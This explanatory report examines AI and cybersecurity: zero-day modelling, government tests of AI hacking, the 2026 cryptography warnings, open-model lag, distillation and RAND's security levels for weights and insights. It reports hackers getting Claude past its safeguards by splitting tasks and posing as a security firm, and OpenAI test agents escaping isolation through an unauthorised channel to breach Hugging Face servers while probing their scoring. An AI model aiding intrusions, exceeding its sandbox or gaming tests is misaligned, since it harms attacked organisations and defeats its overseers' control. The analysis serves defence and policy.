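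The hypothetical example below has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The chance that the attacker holds a particular flaw that the defender missed is p(1 − p), so the chance that it holds at least one is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^20

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Expected zero days | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 50% | 5 | over 99% |
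| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

If better tools raise the share of flaws that both sides find above 5 per cent, the defender is worse off than before until that share reaches 95 per cent. An intruder may need only one zero day, although some operations use several. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility exploited four in Windows.

The example probably makes AI look worse for defenders than it is, because in it the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, and the defender will repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe confirm that greater overlap favours the defender. They also cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so defensive searching does little to reduce the number of flaws attackers can use. The best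 study available in 2019 supported him without settling the question, but it dealt mostly with flaws people had found by hand.

The later advantage for defenders also depends on whether they can cover every route of attack, which is not always possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence at sea to keep favouring the attacker as both sides fire more missiles, because some interceptors miss and a ship can launch only so many at once before they get in each other's way.

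They left attacks with pathogens for later work. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, and someone able to design new pathogens could keep making ones that existing vaccines don't cover, so biology may resemble the missile case. Air filters and masks work against many pathogens at once and might come closer to covering every route of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, but its finding is consistent with how slowly vaccines are produced and delivered.

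### Flaws that stay open

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders fix every flaw they find, but many organisations take months to install patches, and some never do. If defenders fix only a fraction f of the flaws they find, the chance that the attacker can use a particular flaw becomes p(1 − fp).

In the example, both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws. The chance that the attacker has a way in is 18 per cent if defenders fix every flaw they find, but 90 per cent if they fix only nine in ten. If they fix half or fewer, every improvement in the tools gives the attacker more usable flaws. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but AI may add some by helping programmers write more code.

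*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organisations that are slow to defend themselves. It argues that an attacker who invests will beat a defender who does not, regardless of which side would have the advantage if both invested equally. It also draws on a study of Conti, a criminal group that locked victims' files and demanded payment. Conti advertised jobs that required considerable knowledge and training, which suggests that a shortage of skilled staff limited how many attacks it could carry out. AI that did some of this work could remove that limit, and the additional attacks would probably harm schools and small hospitals most.

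Speed also matters, because defenders can catch an intruder partway through an attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. If an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five defences undetected, about 1 attempt in 3,100 succeeds. If faster tools raise that chance to 30 per cent, about 1 in 410 succeeds, which is nearly eight times as many.

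Two extra defences would more than undo the change in this example. Defenders can also slow an attack, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast data can leave the network. Attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so extra speed helps them less. AI therefore does not necessarily defeat a well-built defence, but an organisation with one or two weak barriers has much less room to adapt.

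### What AI systems can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own, based on the time a human expert would need. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. After a year, models could complete tasks almost three times as long at the first rate, and almost six times as long at the second.

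Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially outperformed both trends. AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend, and it describes its task set as narrow.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in sequence. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it from start to finish, as described in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the results that AISI published in May:

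| Range | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | Not stated |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But even a rate at the bottom of that range would matter to an attacker who could try again at little expense. The tests begin after the model has gained initial access to the network, so they leave out the break-in. They also measure only attack, and a defender with the same model might find and close the route first.

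In June 2026, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks on important systems could come within months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* adds that the agencies urged organisations to use AI deliberately for defence and to make sure their controls would work during a real incident.

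### Intrusions that AI carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, gives the most detailed account of a real attack run largely by AI. The company said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them.

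The hackers built a system that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for weaknesses, write attack software, collect passwords and sort through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. To get past Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the attack into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm.

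Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, and as a company that sells AI, it may gain from reports of how capable AI is. The report is good evidence that a well-resourced group found AI useful for espionage, but it doesn't show how many of the break-ins the group could have managed without it. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the evidence, though the company did not measure how much time this saved.

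OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI had not intended. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

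RAND's classes of attackers cover outsiders and employees, and the breach gives developers reason to add their own AI systems to the list. An agent that can read a company's code and start programs has much of the access of a trusted employee, and the company may run hundreds of copies. The breach shows that a test environment can fail to contain an AI system, though not that agents could take a well-guarded model's weights or would try to. Developers therefore need barriers that still work if an agent behaves in ways nobody planned.

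### Giving defenders a head start

Defenders gain most from AI when it finds a weakness before anyone depends on the affected product. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for making digital signatures, which prove who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. Experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

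The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK was not a standard or in wide use. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it. Defenders therefore learned of the weakness while HAWK was still easy to avoid. But $100,000 is well within the budget that RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate, which could do similar work if it had access to a comparable model.

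Developers have tried to delay that access. Anthropic let only vetted organisations use Mythos, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak.

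The example with 20 flaws gives a rough idea of how much a head start can help defenders. If each side finds 20 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has a 97 per cent chance of holding at least one zero day. If new AI lets the defender find 90 per cent while the attacker still finds 20 per cent, that chance falls to 33 per cent. Once the attacker gets the same AI, the chance rises to 85 per cent if the defender still finds 90 per cent, but is about 17 per cent if the defender has reached 99 per cent by then.

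These figures again assume that defenders repair what they find. Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while, since they can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw. Vetting tends to favour large companies over the volunteers who maintain public software, although millions of people may rely on their work. If attackers stole a copy of the model, defenders would lose their head start immediately, so their advantage depends partly on how well the developer protects the weights.

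### The cryptography warnings of 2026

Defenders can't repair cryptography quickly, because many devices and programs contain their own encryption software and replacing a method everywhere takes years. A weakness in an encryption method can expose secrets even in organisations that have made no mistakes.

Much of the internet still relies on two older encryption and signature methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both, although existing ones are far too weak. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacements meant to resist them. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both depend on hard mathematical problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

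In late November 2026 people began to fear that AI had broken these replacements, after an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than any in use.

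For keys of ordinary size, the new method is much slower than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The Tech Portal reports the review group's estimate that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. Anthropic still said the result made it less confident in the long-term security of the kind of lattice that both standards use. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the reviewers expected improvements to the attack soon. They advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards and to combine methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery would not defeat both.

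Officials were more worried about a separate discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies confirmed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA sounded more concerned in its own warning, saying that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

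The two statements are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the joint statement concerns attacks today, while the NSA is also considering data that must stay secret for years. The joint wording is also consistent with a threat to a few systems now or to many later.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption and said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later.

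Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which methods are affected, how the attacks work, how much computing power they need or exactly when the companies found them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. The weaknesses are probably in older methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, since the proposed remedy is to adopt the new standards. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

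The NSA had reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, or at least to confine it to small teams working closely with the agency. The companies replied that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are withholding their methods, although rivals can infer from the announcement that there is something to find. Saying nothing would have given organisations less reason to upgrade. Waiting to publish also has drawbacks. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's lattice papers came out, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why the company had first allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" to develop.

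### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper can record encrypted data today and keep it until someone learns to break the encryption. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a company's files must stay secret for 20 years, and it finishes upgrading its encryption in 2030. A file it sends with the old encryption in 2029 must stay secret until 2049. If anyone breaks the old encryption before then, the upgrade will not protect an existing recording of that file.

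This matters more when the information stays sensitive for longer. A password that changes every month is soon useless to an attacker, but a patient's genome can reveal facts about the patient and their relatives for decades.

Digital signatures are less exposed to this problem. Someone who breaks a signature method in 2040 can forge new messages but learns no secrets from old ones. This helps explain why US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, but until the end of 2031 to change how those systems sign messages.

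Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that by October 2025 most human traffic on its network already used post-quantum encryption. Progress is slower elsewhere, and ITPro cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies are on course to deploy the necessary protections in time. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says that specialists also want systems that let engineers replace an encryption method without rebuilding everything around it, in case the new standards prove weaker than expected. Federal agencies have until 2035 to move their remaining systems, eight years after OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish.

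## How long a protected AI capability stays scarce

A developer that keeps others from obtaining a powerful model gives defenders time to prepare. Meanwhile, rivals build their own models, and some publish the weights. If rivals reach the same capability within months, guarding the original gives defenders only those months. Whether guarding it is worthwhile depends largely on what defenders can finish in that time.

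### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

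Epoch's method favours open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score must exceed the leader's, the lag grows to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

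Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, criticizes the standard comparisons for using very simple tools for coding tasks instead of the programs the models learned to work with.

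AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The best open model in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June and did as well on short tasks as closed models released in February. On a longer simulated attack, it got about as far as a closed model released the previous November. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, which include no estimate of how soon an open model will match the best closed one at virology.

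AISI also cautioned against treating its figures as a prediction of when open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 completed 50 attacks in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

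On that test, an open model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a broader set of hacking tests, still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The average lag can therefore be a poor guide to the lag on one skill, because a single release may close most of the gap on that skill.

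The lag these figures measure differs from how long a secret lasts, too. It starts at a model's release, when the developer may already have had the model for months. It ends when an open model catches up, though a closed competitor may do so much sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. The figures also reflect a world in which companies leak. If leaks help rivals catch up, better security would lengthen the lag, so a short lag today does not prove that secrecy is useless.

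### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing power. A better architecture may learn more from each calculation, for example, and cleaner data wastes fewer calculations on useless text. At the historical rate of one halving about every eight months, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance after t months is

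C(t) = C(0) · 2^(−t/8)

If the number of chips needed to train a given AI capability halves every eight months, a training run that once needed 1,000 chips would need about 710 after four months, 350 after a year and 125 after two years. Restricting a rival's access to chips would therefore delay the capability but not prevent it permanently.

The leader keeps improving while rivals catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms bring about a threefold gain each year and that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fivefold. Together, these increase the leader's effective computing power roughly 15-fold each year. A rival with the same algorithms but a tenth of the hardware would trail by ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about ten months, if its hardware grew at the same rate. If its algorithms were also a year out of date, it would trail by about fifteen months.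 On these rough assumptions, keeping a year of algorithmic progress secret adds only about five months to the lead, because most of the leader's growth comes from hardware.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of algorithms making up for scarce hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, though they were trained with about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek gave $5.6 million as the cost of V3's final training run, which excludes earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, so a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have done the same.

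### Independent rediscovery

A rival may find the same technique without stealing anything. OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered the cryptographic weaknesses that they announced in December 2026. Selling a product can also reveal the technique behind it. Once companies were selling reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, competitors could see that the approach worked and try to reproduce it. A small change to a training method may leave no visible trace and stay secret longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

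It is hard to tell how much of this rediscovery is independent. Researchers change employers, read the same papers and talk to one another, so two companies with similar results may have relied on the same hint without recording it.

### Distillation

Distillation means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the original cost, and the developer can do this without access to the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling somebody else's model is disputed.

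In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes several methods Anthropic said it had detected. Some users tried to make Claude reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than a bare answer. Others had Claude grade other models' answers. Anthropic banned accounts, blocked the internet addresses of certain organisations and made its models show only a summary of their reasoning.

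China rejected the accusations and promised countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. Tom's Hardware treats as speculation the idea that distillation explains the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other firms' models, including one from Moonshot, to generate early training data. Suspicious requests show that somebody tried to distil a model, but not how much the resulting model gained.

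A developer whose accounts are blocked can still buy records of other people's conversations with a model. A business that legitimately uses Claude or ChatGPT accumulates thousands of questions and answers, and some outside services sell such logs, while the AI company sees only ordinary customers. Resellers also forward requests from countries where the company does not offer its models.

A developer can make distillation much harder by limiting who may use a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still came close to its performance on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have distilled weaker models that were on general sale, or may not have needed distillation. Either way, restricting the strongest model did not keep its hacking ability scarce for long.

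### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but its researchers' ideas are scattered across code, documents, chat messages, slides and the researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest looking at how complex an insight is, how many people need it, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Complex insights, such as training code that runs to tens of thousands of lines, are the hardest to take unnoticed.

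They list 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are new:

- getting an employee to reveal an insight in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- planting material in training data so that a model later leaks the insight

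Several older methods also become more dangerous. A hidden microphone can pick up a complete idea, though it is of little use for stealing terabytes of weights. Attackers can compromise the public software that most AI researchers rely on, and the specialists rated this as feasible for every class of attacker. A company's own coding assistant may also show employees material from projects they have no permission to see.

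The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how simple the copying can be. US prosecutors, who charged him in March 2024, said that from May 2022 he had pasted confidential material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The material concerned Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them in large data centres. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

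Chip designs fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, but an employee could copy a training recipe in the same way. The verdict came more than three and a half years after the copying began, and a conviction cannot undo the copying. The verdict also did not measure how much development time the files could have saved a competitor.

### RAND's five levels for insights

Each insight security level (ISL) corresponds to the attacker class of the same number and includes the measures of the levels below it. A company must also protect its weights to a suitable standard, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

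| Level | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; intrusion detection; no automatic scripts in office documents | Very small |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks; access according to a person's role; sensitive research only for teams that need it; security training and exit procedures | Small |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; checks on outside software | No personal devices or removable drives for research; limits on copying text and capturing screens |
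| ISL4 | Production systems with no outside connection; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; encryption between compartments; rooms shielded against radio and sound leaks | Remote work only from approved fixed places; strict rules on foreign travel, publications and social media; a duty to report relationships; no cloud-based coding assistants |
| ISL5 | Completely isolated facilities; government-style clearance; separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work on insights; travel restrictions; possibly living quarters on site |

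Many leading developers probably already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and defence contractors work under rules similar to ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 could take years to prepare and may need government help with buildings and vetting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that ISL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority state operations. They leave each company to decide which insights to protect. A company might reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a much lower one for its ideas.

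### Compartments and their costs

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work so that each person knows only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting insights because a company can limit how much each employee learns but cannot take back what they have learned.

A hypothetical company has 500 researchers and ten important insights, and each researcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking everything they know in a given year. If everyone knows all ten insights, the chance that all ten leak that year is 39 per cent. If the company splits the staff into ten groups of 50, each with one insight, the chance that any particular insight leaks falls to about 5 per cent. Splitting the staff this way limits how much each leak reveals, but the chance that at least one insight leaks is still 39 per cent.

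At ISL2, compartmentalization is little more than a habit of sharing sensitive work only with the people who need it. ISL3 adds codewords, technical controls on access, and written lists of who may enter each compartment. At ISL4, the operating system separates compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot open files in another. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

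A rule against research groups talking to each other conflicts with how AI research works. A researcher may improve a model by combining a new architecture with a new way of cleaning data, which is difficult if the two ideas belong to different groups. Separate groups may also repeat each other's failed experiments. Restrictions on conferences, publications and travel also cut researchers off from outside ideas, and may lead some to work elsewhere.

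Secrecy that slows research also shrinks the lead it is meant to protect. If security made a company's researchers 10 per cent less productive, the company would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. A four-month lead would disappear in a little over three years, unless the security also slowed rivals by cutting off leaks. Strict compartmentalization could therefore lengthen or shorten a lead, depending on how much of the rivals' progress comes from leaks, which nobody has measured.

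The specialists RAND consulted largely agreed that strong protection would be costly and might be necessary, but they disagreed about when it was justified. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted their value. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so their judgements are better evidence about attacks than about lost productivity.

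### What a four-month delay can buy

Delaying attackers' access to a capability is most useful when defenders start work on a remedy at once and can finish it before the delay ends. If the remedy takes R months and the delay lasts d months, attackers have the capability for R − d months before the remedy is ready. If d is at least R, the remedy is ready by the time attackers get the capability.

| Defence | Time needed | Exposure without a delay | Exposure after a four-month delay |
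|---|---|---|---|
| A software patch that installs itself | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| A patch that a hospital must test and install by hand | 9 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| A vaccine against a known virus | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| No remedy | Never | Permanent | Permanent, but four months later |

Software provides the best real example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model arrived. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restrictions helped. But CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about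 as many as in the previous 14 months.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the repair reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who opened a malicious web page. Some people update slowly even after a repair is delivered, so Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Delivering repairs faster may help a software maker as much as an extra month of secrecy.

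Vaccines are a harder case, since developers can use the delay only to work against viruses they already know about. Four months could still be enough to stockpile masks or improve how DNA manufacturers screen orders. An AI company can also use the time to improve its own monitoring and refusals, but these won't restrain users if a rival releases an open model with the same capability.

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability achieves little if the company also hides it from hospitals and software makers, because they will not know what to prepare for. A delay also mostly postpones the harm when no remedy exists, or when the people responsible for providing one lack money or staff. For example, a criminal clones a voice to defraud a pensioner in May instead of January.

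Delaying a capability still has some value if it poses a continuing risk of disaster. If the capability created a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every year, keeping it out of reach for four months would avoid about a third of a percentage point of risk. That could justify considerable expense if the catastrophe might kill millions, though it would leave the later risk unchanged.

### Evidence that would settle the value of delay

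Developers could tell independent testers when a model first reached a dangerous capability inside the company, not just when they released it. Testers could then use private tests to measure how long rivals took to match it in each field, such as hacking or biology. AISI's results cover only hacking.

Comparing how quickly open models match restricted closed models and widely available ones would help show how capabilities spread. If the restricted models took much longer to match, distillation would probably be important. If both took equally long, rediscovery or leaked insights would be more likely explanations. Researchers would need to compare many models, because companies tend to restrict their most capable ones, which are harder to match anyway.

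The most useful measure of the delay's benefits would be the number of the 10,000 vulnerabilities that had working patches on users' machines when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. If most did, a delay of less than five months prevented a good deal of harm. If most were still open, it was more important for software makers to patch faster than for Anthropic to keep the capability secret longer.

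## Whether model weights can be protected from states

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model's capabilities the same day, so defenders lose any extra time that secrecy gave them. Established security practice can stop most ordinary hackers, but specialists disagree about whether any company could keep out a major state. In a 2024 report, RAND listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use them and proposed defences to match.

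### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. A method qualified if RAND found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the specialists who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several of them said states had used it in secret.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
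| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from a computer as it works |
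| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | 3 | Planting malicious code in software that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Training a spy to apply for a job |

Some of these methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A patch for the flaw had been out for more than two years. People who recruit insiders can also hide whom they work for. An intelligence officer could tell a researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the stolen files will help slow it down.

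RAND's specialists scored how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker. For exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, the scores were under 20 per cent for amateurs and over 80 per cent for leading states. Each score covers one attempt at one step of an attack, against an average technology company with only basic security.

Stealing the weights usually takes several steps, but a state can try more than once. Suppose a theft needs three steps and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of completing each. One operation then succeeds about half the time, and at least one of four operations succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. With a 20 per cent chance at each step, the chance that at least one of four operations succeeds is about 3 per cent. The example treats the attempts as independent, although defenders who notice the first attempt would probably make the second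 one harder.

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates but feasible for states. States also pay less per attack than the price of a software flaw suggests, because they can use the same flaw against many targets. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A company would find it significantly harder to protect its weights from its own government.

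### Five levels of security

RAND matched each security level to a class of attackers. It generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method the defence stops. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates; a second proof of identity at login; access logs | None specified |
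| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Encrypted weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; tests by outside hackers | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that resist copying; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme | Two |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; limits on output that hardware enforces; confidential computing; staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies | Four |
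| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection; supervision of everyone who enters; very few trusted suppliers | Eight |

An independent layer is a defence that still works when the others have failed. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, two independent layers would let through one attack in 4, and eight would let through one in 256. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several.

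RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It thought off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some equipment needed for SL5 did not yet exist, even though RAND had excluded measures from SL5 that would need new scientific research.

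### Copies, people and interfaces

Every extra copy of the weights must be guarded, because an attacker who finds a neglected one can ignore the defences around the rest. Companies do lose track of data, as Microsoft did in 2023 when its AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential material. SL3 therefore allows only a few central copies and bars researchers from making more for convenience.

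Reducing the number of people with access to model weights leaves a spy with fewer employees to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Some of the specialists RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

Two-person approval guards against a single corrupt employee. At SL3, anyone who wants to copy the full weights to a new data centre needs permission from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. A spy must then corrupt or deceive more than one of them, which may not be hard if they approve requests out of habit.

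Most employees need to use a model but have no need to read its weights. RAND suggests three ways to give them one without the other:

- The security team approves a small set of functions, such as sending text to the model and receiving text back.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected machine, which limits how much data can come out.
- Researchers work without limits in a sealed room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

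Functions need careful approval, because even one that returns a single weight would let an employee copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, so both safety researchers and product developers would have to adapt it or use it in the sealed room.

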